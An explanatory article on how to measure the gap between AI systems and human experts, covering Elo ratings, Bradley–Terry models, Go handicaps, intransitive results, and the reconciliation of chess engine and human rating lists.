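# How to measure the gap between AI and human expertise: Elo, handicaps, win probability and logarithmic scales

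## The ways of stating how far AI is ahead

Researchers compare AI systems with human experts by giving both the same task, such as a game to play, events to forecast or a piece of work to complete. An AI system's superhuman margin is the size of its lead over the best humans. This margin has no single unit. Chess players state it in rating points, Go players often in handicap stones, poker players in money, and people who study general-purpose AI in the length of the tasks a system can complete. The choice of unit matters for oversight, in which people check the work of an AI system that may be better at that work than they are, because overseers want to know how large the lead is now and when it will become too large for their checks to work.

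In Go, two players compete to surround territory on a board of 361 points, and AI's lead over humans can look very different depending on the unit used. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, was more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked human when using 512 playouts a move (a playout is one line of play that the program explores before choosing). At that gap, the human would win about one game in thirty. But in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The newspaper put that head start at 18.5 points, about a twentieth of the board.

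Both descriptions can be right. Strong players seldom lose a lead, so a modest advantage on the board becomes a near-certain win. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported a 99% win rate for Shin's opening position in the deciding game. But the comparison is loose, because the rating estimate is four years older than the match, Shin had five hours on the clock while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and three games is a very small sample.

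### Expected score, odds and rating points

The simplest way to state a lead is to say how often the stronger side wins. Chess games can also end in draws, so chess players use the expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. An expected score of 75% could mean that, in every four games, the stronger side wins three and loses one, or wins two and draws two.

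Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, built a rating system on this quantity. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) in 1970. Every player carries a number, and the Elo difference *d* between two players fixes the expected score *E* of the stronger one:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Elo difference | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds in the stronger player's favour |
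|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

The Elo formula is based on odds, which are a player's expected score divided by the opponent's. Suppose one player beats a typical opponent at odds of 6 to 1, and another beats the same opponent at 2 to 1. The Elo system assumes that the better player will beat the other at 6/2, or 3 to 1. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, explains why that might hold. It treats a contest as a series of exchanges in which each side does well or badly. The contest continues if both do well or both do badly, and ends the first time one side does well while the other does badly. A side's odds of winning such a contest are its own odds of doing well in an exchange divided by the other side's.

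*Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) starts from the same idea, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Each player has a strength *S*, and A beats B with probability S_A / (S_A + S_B). A player who wins 75% of the time therefore has three times the opponent's strength. This ratio is just the odds of winning and has no further meaning. Ratios soon become unwieldy, so the Elo system uses a logarithmic rating *R*, defined by S = 10^(R/400), which turns ratios of strength into differences in rating.

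The 400 is an accident of chess history. The US federation already sorted its members into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a gap of one class to give the stronger player an expected score of 75%. That is odds of 3 to 1, which have a base-10 logarithm of 0.477. Elo rounded this to 0.5, which makes 200 points half of 400 and the expected score 76%. An expected score of exactly 75% takes a gap of 191 points. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 500 points to everybody's rating changes no predictions, as Wise notes.

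After an event, a federation typically changes each player's rating by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) applies this rule to AI models that play Go, and reports a correlation of 0.92 between their ratings and their scores on a Go benchmark. The rule suits people who play a few dozen games, but it can produce very inaccurate ratings for software that plays hundreds. In Wise's example of a 400-game match, a player rated 1250 wins 65% of the games against an equally rated opponent. That result corresponds to a rating gap of about 108 points, but processing it as a single batch with a large K raises the winner's rating to 8210. Engine developers can avoid the problem by fitting all the ratings to all the games at once, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, did with about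 21,000 games.

Large rating differences are hard to measure precisely, even with a sound method. A player rated 800 points below an opponent is expected to score one point in a hundred games, and a player rated 1,200 points below is expected to score one in a thousand. At this range, even a large change in the rating gap barely changes the percentage score, so the estimate depends on a handful of upsets. Small differences are also hard to measure, and Wise estimates that reliably detecting a 20-point advantage takes hundreds of games. Elo himself acknowledged that ratings are imprecise, comparing the process to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick tied to a rope swaying in the wind.

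*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* bases its 600-point estimate for KataGo on the results of an older program, ELF OpenGo, rather than on games between KataGo and top humans. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. A perfect record implies infinite odds, for which the formula gives no usable number, so the paper assumes a win rate of at least 90% against the strongest human and counts that as 400 points. It then adds and subtracts the differences between programs to reach a figure for KataGo with 512 playouts.

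Each link in that chain adds error. A 20–0 record is statistically consistent with a true win rate of 83%, according to a footnote in the paper, and 83% is worth about 277 points rather than 400. Another link comes from a match in which the weaker program won 27 games out of 3,200, which the paper converts to about 823 points. If it had won 20, the link would have been about 50 points longer. So the lead could easily be a hundred points larger or smaller than the estimate, even if differences add up along the chain. The paper calls that assumption critical, and it sometimes doesn't hold.

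### Handicaps and margins

A handicap is an advantage given to the weaker side to make a contest even, such as extra stones in Go, the removal of an opponent's pawn or piece in chess, or more thinking time in either game. The handicap that brings the expected score to 50% measures the lead as the amount of material or time the stronger player can give up before losing the advantage. An Elo difference instead measures how reliably the stronger player wins from an equal start. Converting stones into rating points requires evidence of how much a stone is worth to the players concerned, which the Elo formula doesn't provide.

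A margin is the amount a player wins by, measured in points of territory in Go or money in poker. Ratings ignore it, so a Go player who wins by half a point gains as much as one who wins by fifty. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large dataset of professional Go games, criticises programs that report only a win rate, because their win rate fluctuates dramatically when the score is close. A slip worth a point or two can change the likely winner of a close game but barely affects the win rate in a lopsided one.

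Margins can mislead too, because they reflect what the players were trying to do as well as how good they are. In the deciding game of the 2026 match, Shin started 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained seven points but lost. Shin may have given up some of those points deliberately, since a player who is ahead has good reason to trade points for safety. Seoul Shinmun, in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), credited Shin's win to a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. This is less of a problem in poker, where the object of the game is to win money.

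### Logarithms of odds and of other things

An Elo rating is already a logarithm, so choosing between Elo and another log-skill scale means choosing which quantity to take the logarithm of. A log-skill scale is any scale on which equal steps multiply some underlying quantity by the same factor. On the Elo scale, that quantity is the odds of winning, and every 400 points multiplies them by ten. Other log-skill scales use computing power or the length of the tasks a system can complete. On a task-length scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

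Whether two such scales agree is an empirical question, and for KataGo they agree rather well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* plots the ratings of several KataGo networks against the logarithm of how much each one searches before moving, and the lines are nearly straight. Extending one of these lines from 1,600 to 80,000 search steps per move, a factor of 50, adds about 834 points, or roughly 150 points for each doubling of search. This multiplies the odds of winning by about 120, so strength measured this way grows a little faster than search.

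On this evidence, a Go programmer could state a lead in doublings of search or in Elo and convert between them. But the ratings come from games that the networks played against one another, so the conversion rate may not hold against human opponents, let alone in another field. A lead stated as a multiple of computing power is hard to interpret without such a rate. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* puts KataGo's advantage over ELF OpenGo in learning efficiency at a factor of about 50, but readers can't work out from that number alone how often KataGo wins.

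### Rankings, intervals and forecasts

A ranking shows only who is ahead of whom. On an interval scale, a difference of one unit also means the same thing everywhere, as a degree does on a thermometer. Elo ratings are meant to form an interval scale for expected score, so a 200-point lead should give the stronger player an expected score of 76% whether the two are club players or grandmasters. The University at Buffalo notes use this to divide chess into 200-point classes, with eleven from an adult beginner to the world champion and four more from the best humans to the best computers. If the classes are equal, the engines' lead is a bit more than a third of the entire human range. The comparison depends on that assumption, and even if it holds, the classes are equal only in expected score. They may differ in how much study it takes to climb them and in how hard it is for the lower player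 to follow the higher one's reasoning.

An order-preserving transformation is a rescaling that keeps every ranking and may change the size of every gap. Taking a logarithm is one example. Converting ratings into expected scores against a fixed opponent is another. Wise describes a ladder of players, each of whom beats the one below 75% of the time, and it is easy to put the same four players on three scales:

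| Player | Strength | Rating above player A | Expected score against player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 191 | 75% |
| C | 9 | 382 | 90% |
| D | 27 | 573 | 96% |

As we go up the ladder, the gaps in strength grow from 2 to 6 to 18, the gaps in rating stay at 191, and the gaps in expected score shrink from 25 percentage points to 15 to about 6. If A is the best human and the other three are successive versions of an AI system, the system's progress is accelerating, steady or slowing down, depending on the column. The order is the same in every column, and so is the date of parity, when the AI system draws level with the human.

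FIDE transformed its own rating list in this way in March 2024. Its statistician, Jeffrey Sonas, had found that the ratings predicted results badly, mainly below 2000. The federation compressed ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 and one rated 1900 moved to 1940. Players in that range stayed in the same order and played no better or worse than before, but the gap between those two players fell from 400 points to 240, and the stronger one's predicted score fell from 91% to 80%.

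Ratings predict results, so FIDE could tell from game results that its old rating gaps were wrong. The odds and the logarithm of the odds predict exactly the same results, so the choice of which to report has to depend on what the number is for.

For describing a present lead, the choice between odds, ratings and expected scores is mostly a matter of clarity, because the Elo formula converts each into the others. A 400-point rating lead is equivalent to odds of 10 to 1 or an expected score of 91%. Handicaps and margins add information that these three measures don't contain.

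The other purpose is to forecast when a lead will pass some limit, such as the largest gap across which human overseers still catch an AI system's errors. Forecasters usually do this by extending a trend, often as a straight line, but a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose an AI system starts level with the best human and climbs Wise's ladder at one rung a year, so that after two years it has nine times the human's strength. Extending its ratings in a straight line gives 27 times the human's strength after three years. Extending its last two strength ratios, 3 and 9, gives 15 times, and extending its last two expected scores, 75% and 90%, gives an impossible score of 105%.

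## What theory says a rating difference can mean

The Elo formula converts any rating difference into an expected score. It can be accurate for every pair of players only if their results meet a particular condition, which is easiest to see by deriving the formula from the odds.

### Deriving the formula

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, published the underlying model in the late 1920s. He used it to analyse the New York chess tournament of 1924, according to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026). Around the same time, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a similar method for comparing sensations two at a time. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952. It is now called the Bradley-Terry model, and Elo's system is closely related to it.

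Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways to arrive at the model. One of the shortest, which they credit to the statistician I. J. Good, starts by requiring odds to multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1.

To get from there to ratings, pick any player Z as a reference, and let each player's strength *S* be that player's odds against Z. A's odds against B must then equal A's odds against Z times Z's odds against B:

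odds of A beating B = S_A × (1 / S_B) = S_A / S_B

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Choosing a different reference player multiplies every strength by the same constant, so their ratios don't change. Elo ratings are 400 times the base-10 logarithms of these strengths, which gives the Elo formula. Conversely, if players' results obey the formula, their odds must multiply.

Elo ratings can reproduce the results among three players only if the odds multiply. A score of 76% corresponds to odds of about 3.16 to 1, so if A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, A's odds against C must be 3.16 × 3.16, or 10 to 1, which is a score of 91%. If A actually scored 80% or 97% against C, A would still clearly be the best of the three, but no three ratings could reproduce all the results.

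### A clear order without a consistent scale

A game is transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. It is additive if the logarithms of the odds also add up, as the Elo formula requires. Every additive game is transitive, but a transitive game need not be additive. Here is an example, in which each row gives a player's chance of beating the others:

| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
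|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. These results clearly rank the players A, B, C. If the game were additive, though, the odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C would multiply to 13.5 to 1, and A would beat C 93% of the time.

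If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings put B about 25 points above A. They predict that A will score 46% against B, but the true figure is 60%. The ratings put the top two players in the wrong order, and playing more games won't correct this.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, use a family of tables like this one to show that Elo can misrank players even in a transitive game. The trouble arises when the best player wins narrowly against everyone and the second-best player crushes the third. Their remedy is to give each player a second number. In a transitive game, their formula is:

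log-odds of A beating B = v_A × v_B × (s_A − s_B)

Here *s* is a player's strength and *v* is the player's "consistency". A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If every *v* equals 1, the formula reduces to Elo's. In the table above, A gets a higher strength than B but a much lower consistency. A lead in strength therefore doesn't determine a win rate by itself.

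The formula is a special case of what Bertrand and colleagues call a disc game. A disc game assigns each player a point (*u*, *v*) on a plane and sets the log-odds of A beating B to u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. In a fully cyclic game, a single loop of wins runs through all the players. They also prove that the log-odds of any two-player contest can be split into a sum of disc games, of which at most one is transitive.

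To test the idea, the researchers hid a fifth of the entries in tables of results and tried to predict them. Elo's error was practically zero on an artificial game designed to be additive. On an artificial cyclic game, its mean squared error was 0.079, compared with 0.0000026 for the method that gives each player two numbers. The new method also generally predicted better on tables of games between computer programs. Its gains were largest in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields.

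Bertrand and colleagues took 4.7 million online chess games between strong human players and kept only the pairs who had met more than 80 times. The fitted model was fully transitive. Among human players of the video game StarCraft II, the order was less clear even for pairs who had met more than 200 times, and predictions improved less than they did for the computer programs. So strong human chess players do seem to have a real order, but that doesn't establish that their rating gaps add up.

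Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley–Terry model more directly in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025). They fitted ratings to half of the games in a dataset, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the other half and checked whether adding the first half's ratings improved its predictions for that second half. If the model were true, the added ratings shouldn't help. Using this test or a variant of it, they rejected the model on all eight of their datasets, which included chess, Go, tennis and people's votes between language models' answers.

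Yet Elo still predicted well. On 11.6 million online chess games, its average prediction error was 0.639, and a model with several numbers per player had the same error to three decimal places. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.693. Tang and colleagues explain that a richer model must estimate more about each player, which makes it less accurate when most players have few games. Millions of games also make a model easier to reject, because even tiny departures from it become detectable.

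My reading of these results would be too generous if it stopped at chess between near-equals.

Online players seldom face opponents of very different strength, so these datasets mostly test small gaps. The gap between AI and humans is large, and researchers often estimate it by adding up smaller ones.

Adding up gaps is risky because, in a game that isn't additive, ratings depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that such a game always has at least two schedules of matches that lead to different final ratings. The three players in the table above show how large the effect can be:

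| Pairs that play | B's rating minus A's |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | −70 |
| All three pairs, equally often | +25 |
| A–C and B–C only | +311 |

The players are equally good in every row. KataGo's estimated 600-point lead over the top human came from a chain of matches between programs, so a different chain could have given a different lead even with unlimited games.

### Cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the options can't be ranked. If three players form a cycle in which each scores 76% against the next, Elo gives them all the same rating and predicts 50% for every game.

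Real cycles are usually less tidy. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess model that follows instructions about playing style, contains an example. The developers rated each model by its score against Stockfish, a leading chess program, weakened to a rating of 2000. One version of CHSM8 was rated 1890 and a rival model, Otter, was rated 2021, which correspond to scores of about 35% and 53%. But CHSM8 beat Otter head to head, scoring 56.1%.

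Otter was 21 rating points ahead of Stockfish, Stockfish was 110 ahead of CHSM8, and CHSM8 was 43 ahead of Otter. These leads add up to 174 points, but on a consistent scale they would add up to zero. Otter's lead over Stockfish is small enough to be luck, but with about 1,000 games per pairing, luck is very unlikely to explain the whole 174 points.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan measure this kind of inconsistency by splitting the log-odds into an additive part and a cyclic part. Ratings can represent only the additive part. In this example, the cyclic part is 58 points per pairing. The developers of CHSM8 later fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all 64,746 of their games, and they trust the resulting ranking more than the stated precision of the ratings.

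Cycles can also exaggerate progress. If each new version of a program beats the previous one 3 to 1, adding up the gains gives version 10 a lead of more than 900 points over version 5, even if version 10 loses to version 5. The developers of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, trained it against all its earlier versions to avoid such cycles. An opponent that specialises in exploiting one program can also create a cycle, as attacks on the Go program KataGo have done.

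### The curve at large gaps

Even if a game has no cycles, a rating gap means little without a curve that converts it into a score. The Elo formula uses a logistic curve, but Elo's original system, like Thurstone's, used a normal curve. It assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points around the player's average, and that the better performance wins. The difference between two performances then has a standard deviation of 200√2, or about 283 points, and the weaker player's chance of winning is the area in the tail of that difference's normal curve beyond the rating gap.

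| Rating gap | Weaker side's chance, logistic curve | Weaker side's chance, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 13 |
| 800 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 in 90,000 |

The logistic and normal curves are nearly identical for evenly matched players, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth note that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. But they diverge at the large gaps that matter for superhuman AI. If a human scores one point in 101 games against a program, the program's lead is 800 points on the logistic curve and about 660 on the normal one. If a later version cuts the human's score to one point in 1,001 games, the lead grows by 400 points on the logistic curve but only about 215 on the normal one.

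Theory allows either a normal or a logistic curve. If a player's performance is the average of many small influences, it tends towards a normal distribution. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth show that the logistic curve follows if performance is instead the largest of many influences. Neither assumption is obviously right for a chess game.

Results favour the logistic curve, at least for humans. According to Plus' *Deciding who's top*, weaker chess players win more often than Elo's original model predicted, which is why modern systems use the logistic version. Elo himself discussed the logistic function in *The Rating of Chessplayers Past and Present* (1978). But FIDE's 2003 handbook still derived its expected scores from the normal distribution, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to the official tables.

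The tables give odd results for very large rating differences. A 750-point favourite has an expected score of exactly 100%, according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, whereas the logistic curve gives 98.7%. The rating difference implied by a perfect score is indeterminate, and the regulations of FIDE (2023) show it "notionally as 800".

FIDE also used to treat any gap above 400 points as 400 when updating ratings, so even an overwhelming favourite gained 0.8 points per win. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reported that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games against opponents rated 2250 or lower. FIDE dropped the cap for players rated 2650 and above in October 2025.

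Actual results at large gaps don't match either curve perfectly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports on 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points. The favourites scored 88.2%, whereas the logistic curve predicts 91% and the normal curve 92%. On the logistic curve, 88.2% corresponds to a gap of about 350 points. The curve may be wrong, but errors in the ratings would produce the same pattern, because players with unusually high ratings have often been lucky.

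### Whether a rating is more than a ranking

A more basic objection comes from measurement theory, the study of what numbers on a scale can represent. According to this objection, game results can show that one player is better than another, but not that one gap in skill is twice as large as another. FIDE calls its own rating scale "an arbitrary one".

Education researchers have had a similar argument about test scores, and their models are closely related. In the Rasch model, a standard model of exam results, the chance that a pupil passes a test is a logistic function of the pupil's ability minus the test's difficulty. The test plays the same role as a chess opponent.

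Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined whether the gap in reading scores between black and white children in the United States grows during the first years of school. They applied transformations that preserve the order of the scores to data from two large surveys. Plausible transformations reversed the gap's growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

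A gap can grow on one scale and shrink on another, even when both scales rank people identically. Suppose two pupils score 10 and 20 in kindergarten, and 50 and 65 in third grade. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15, but it has shrunk on a logarithmic scale because the better pupil's score has gone from double the other's to 1.3 times it.

Better data doesn't necessarily settle the matter. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compares a bounded ability scale with a conventional unbounded one on simulated exam results. In a test of growth over time, the correlation between estimated and true rankings was 0.831 on the bounded scale and 0.830 on the unbounded one. When the exam was so easy that a quarter of the pupils got everything right, neither scale separated those pupils.

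Defenders of Elo can rightly reply that ratings have to predict results. Suppose A is 200 points above B, and C is 200 points above D, so both favourites score 76%. Stretching the top of the scale could turn the first gap into 300 points and leave the second at 200. The ranking would stay the same, but a 300-point gap and a 200-point gap would now both correspond to a score of 76%. If equal differences must predict equal scores, we can only add a constant to every rating or change the size of the unit. In an additive game, results therefore determine the spacing between players.

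We can even use this to test whether the logistic or the normal curve fits the results better. If A scores 76% against B and B scores 76% against C, the logistic curve predicts that A will score 90.9% against C, and the normal curve predicts 92.1%. A few thousand games could distinguish the two, and a longer ladder of players would make the difference easier to detect.

"Twice as far ahead" can still mean two different things. If a program beats the best human at odds of 10 to 1, a program with twice the strength ratio would win at 20 to 1, while one with twice the Elo lead would win at 100 to 1. Game results can't decide between the two meanings, because both scales make the same predictions.

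A scale that predicts results can still be uneven in other respects. The University at Buffalo notes compare FIDE ratings with two measures of how well people choose their moves. Before FIDE compressed its lower ratings in 2024, the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice formed a curve when plotted against rating, while the average size of players' errors formed a straight line. After the change, the share of matching moves formed a straight line and the average error curved below 1800. The notes suggest that the remaining curve may come from the way they scale errors. Even so, a player's rating can rise steadily while one measure of the quality of their moves does not.

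The reply also works only within one game and among players whose results connect them. Chess results can't show that a 400-point lead in chess equals a 400-point lead in Go, and rating players on longer matches instead of single games widens every gap. Superhuman programs are only weakly connected to humans, so the spacing at the top comes mainly from games between programs. Applying that spacing to humans assumes that rating differences in the game add up across the whole range.

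In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang gave their scale a meaning outside the test by replacing each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant, although before the correction it seemed to grow rapidly in the early school years. The equivalent for AI oversight would be to replace each rating gap with the share of errors that overseers catch at that gap, which requires experiments on oversight as well as game results.

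## Rating lists for engines and humans

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest FIDE rating of any human, 2882, in May 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess programs, or engines, are rated on separate lists. The volunteer testers at CCRL (2026) rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on their blitz list of 16 May 2026. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's gives a superhuman margin of 910 points.

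Other lists give different margins. In *Real engine ELO*, an online discussion among engine testers, De Billoëz (2026) put the same engine at about 3600 in slower games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists an engine called Reckless at 4101 points in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares.

| Engine list | Top rating used | Lead over 2882 | Human's expected score |
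|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, slower games | about 3600 | 718 | 1 in 63 |
| CCRL, blitz | 3792 | 910 | 1 in 189 |
| CCRL, Fischer random | 4101 | 1,219 | 1 in 1,117 |

The human's expected score varies by a factor of almost 18, and no human played in any of the games behind the engine ratings.

### Linking engine ratings to human ones

A rating describes a player's results against other members of the same pool, so Lichess, a chess website, tells its users not to compare ratings across sites. Engine testers also have to choose an overall level for their lists. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tried for years to match its level to human ratings. It lowered its whole list by about 180 points in several steps between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000, because the top engines looked too strong compared with humans. John Kominek, an engine tester who recounts this history in the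 discussion that De Billoëz started, thinks the data linking the engine and human pools was never as good as the association would have liked.

These corrections still affect claims about when engines overtook people. AI Impacts dates this to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list and the top human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Without the correction in 2000, an engine would have passed Kasparov's rating sooner.

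Raising or lowering every rating on a list by the same amount also can't correct the gaps between them. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the Swedish ratings were too high for the best programs and too low for the worst ones. He reasoned that engines have much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a small advantage in them decides more games between engines than it would against people.

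Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, had some evidence on the size of the effect. He had arranged handicap matches between grandmasters and two generations of engines. Engine lists put the newer generation about 300 points ahead of the older one, but its results against the grandmasters were only about 200 points better. He described this in a 2016 discussion, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, where another tester, Kai Laskos, proposed a rule of thumb:

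FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

A third participant, nimh, compared the quality of the moves that humans and engines played, and arrived at a much flatter conversion. For an engine that CCRL lists at 3600, the choice of conversion matters a great deal:

| Conversion | FIDE equivalent | Lead over 2882 | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3600 | 718 | 1 in 63 |
| Laskos's rule | 3360 | 478 | 1 in 17 |
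| nimh's table | 3130 | 248 | 1 in 5 |

Kaufman called nimh's curve absurd at the top, where it converts 100 extra points on an engine list into only about a dozen on the human one. I find his objection persuasive, but Laskos's rule is also a guess at this level, because there are too few serious games between top humans and top engines to check it.

The error goes the other way for engines at the bottom of the lists. Under Laskos's rule, the two scales are equal at 2800, and weaker engines have a higher rating on the FIDE scale than on CCRL's. Chris Tatham, an amateur whose last official rating was 1456, scored only 28% against his own engine, which CCRL listed at 1441. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (2022), Kaufman later pointed to an engine rated 1009 on CCRL's blitz list, with a claimed rating of 2050 on Lichess.

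An engine's rating also depends on its computer, time limit and reference material. CCRL adjusts its time limits to match the speed of an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. In its blitz games, each engine gets two minutes plus one second a move and can use a book of opening moves and tables of solved endgames. Carlsen earned his 2882 rating in games that lasted hours, without consulting any reference material.

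Opening books can matter a lot against humans. Kaufman prepared one for Rybka that avoided easy drawing lines, and Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated near 2600, managed only two draws in eight games despite having White every time. Kaufman thought Benjamin might have drawn several games against a normal book.

Stockfish plays better with more time, but its rating is about 200 points lower on CCRL's list for slower games than on its blitz list. De Billoëz concluded that at least one list was wrong. Kominek replied that the lists are separate pools, and that extra time reduces every engine's mistakes, which brings their results closer together.

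### Draws and the ceiling of perfect play

Draws become more common as chess players improve. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2024), Milvang analysed 7.67 million games between humans and found that the draw rate rose from 22% when the players' average rating was 1800 to 40% when it was 2400. In *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022), Kominek put the draw rate between equally strong engines near the top of CCRL's slower list at 94% on one processor and 97% on four.

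Draws limit rating gaps. If the weaker side can always draw a share *q* of the games, the stronger side's expected score can't exceed 1 − *q*/2, even if it plays perfectly. With 60% guaranteed draws, the maximum score is 70%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 147 points. With 94%, the maximum is 53%, or 21 points, and with 97% the gap is at most about 10 points.

An engine that rarely loses can still have only a small rating lead. In 932 single-processor games that Kominek examined, Stockfish 15 lost only twice, but its rating was just four points above that of KomodoDragon 3.1. When the two met, Stockfish won five games and drew 51. Komodo made up most of the difference by beating weaker engines more often than Stockfish did.

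Testers can make draws rarer by starting games from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has a clear advantage. The two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. If they are equally good, each may win with the better side, and the two games end level overall. A stronger engine can win with the better side and draw with the worse one.

Ed Schröder, who ran a list based on gambits (openings that sacrifice material), said in the same discussion that such lists clearly showed progress that was hard to see with CCRL's normal openings. But he also thought unusual openings favoured Stockfish's way of searching, so the choice of openings may change which engine looks better as well as how far ahead it is. Draws are still common between top engines. Schröder (2026) reported in *Diary STC rating list* in January that a new version of Stockfish drew 69% of its 3,000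 fast games against Reckless.

Scoring each pair of games as a single result also widens the rating gaps. The Stockfish developers announced in September 2026 that version 19 was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A 44-point lead means an expected score of 56%. Winning three pairs for every one lost would correspond to a 191-point lead if tied pairs didn't count.

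Normalised Elo, a measure that the mathematician Michel Van den Bergh devised for engine testing, takes account of draws in another way. It divides an engine's average score above 50% by the standard deviation of its score in a single game, then multiplies by a constant so that the result matches ordinary Elo for small gaps without draws:

normalised Elo = (800 / ln 10) × (average score − 0.5) / standard deviation

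Suppose an engine scores 53 points in 100 games. If it wins 53 and loses 47, its lead is about 21 points in both ordinary and normalised Elo. If it wins six and draws 94, its ordinary Elo lead is still about 21 points, but its normalised lead is about 88, because the result is much less likely to be luck. Normalised Elo therefore measures how easily testers can detect an improvement. They can't use it to predict a score unless they also know the draw rate.

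Most estimates of the rating of perfect play come from giving an engine more computing power to see where its rating levels off. In one experiment cited in *The Stockfish ELO problem*, Stockfish levelled off near 3500 when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes about a second on a modern processor. In a similar experiment that Kominek ran in January 2023, Stockfish versions 12 to 15.1, which use a small neural network to evaluate positions, levelled off near 3600.

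The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11, which don't use the network, kept climbing past 4000, but these versions weren't really stronger. Above about 260,000 positions a move, Kominek had each version play only against copies of itself with different amounts of computing power, and the older versions kept beating their weaker copies. He expected Stockfish 15.1 to beat Stockfish 10 decisively in a direct match, even though 15.1's rating was hundreds of points lower.

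Kominek found that the newer versions could always draw some of the games from his set of openings, so their plateau may reflect those draws rather than perfect play, and a harder set of openings could raise it. Engines have since passed 3600 on several CCRL lists, including one for Chess324, a variant with rearranged starting positions, where Stockfish 18 has 3829 points. So 3600 isn't a ceiling for chess ratings in general, although these ratings don't refute the estimates, because they come from different pools.

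Perfect play may not have a single rating, even within one pool. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a perfect player could choose any move that keeps the draw. One that chose randomly among those moves would pose few problems for its opponents and draw many games that Stockfish would win. One that set traps would score higher, though neither would make a losing mistake. AI Impacts reported no known upper bound on chess performance.

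### How well Elo predicts lopsided human games

Human games provide a better test of the Elo curve at large gaps, because the players belong to one pool. The favourites generally score less than FIDE's tables predict:

| Favourite and opponent | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points apart, all levels, about 2019–2023 | 76% | 68% |
| 1400 against 1000, same period | 92% | 81% |
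| 1900s against 1400s, 2017–2019 | 92% | 86.6% |
| 2600–2799 against below 2000, 2022–2023 | at least 98% | 96.5% |

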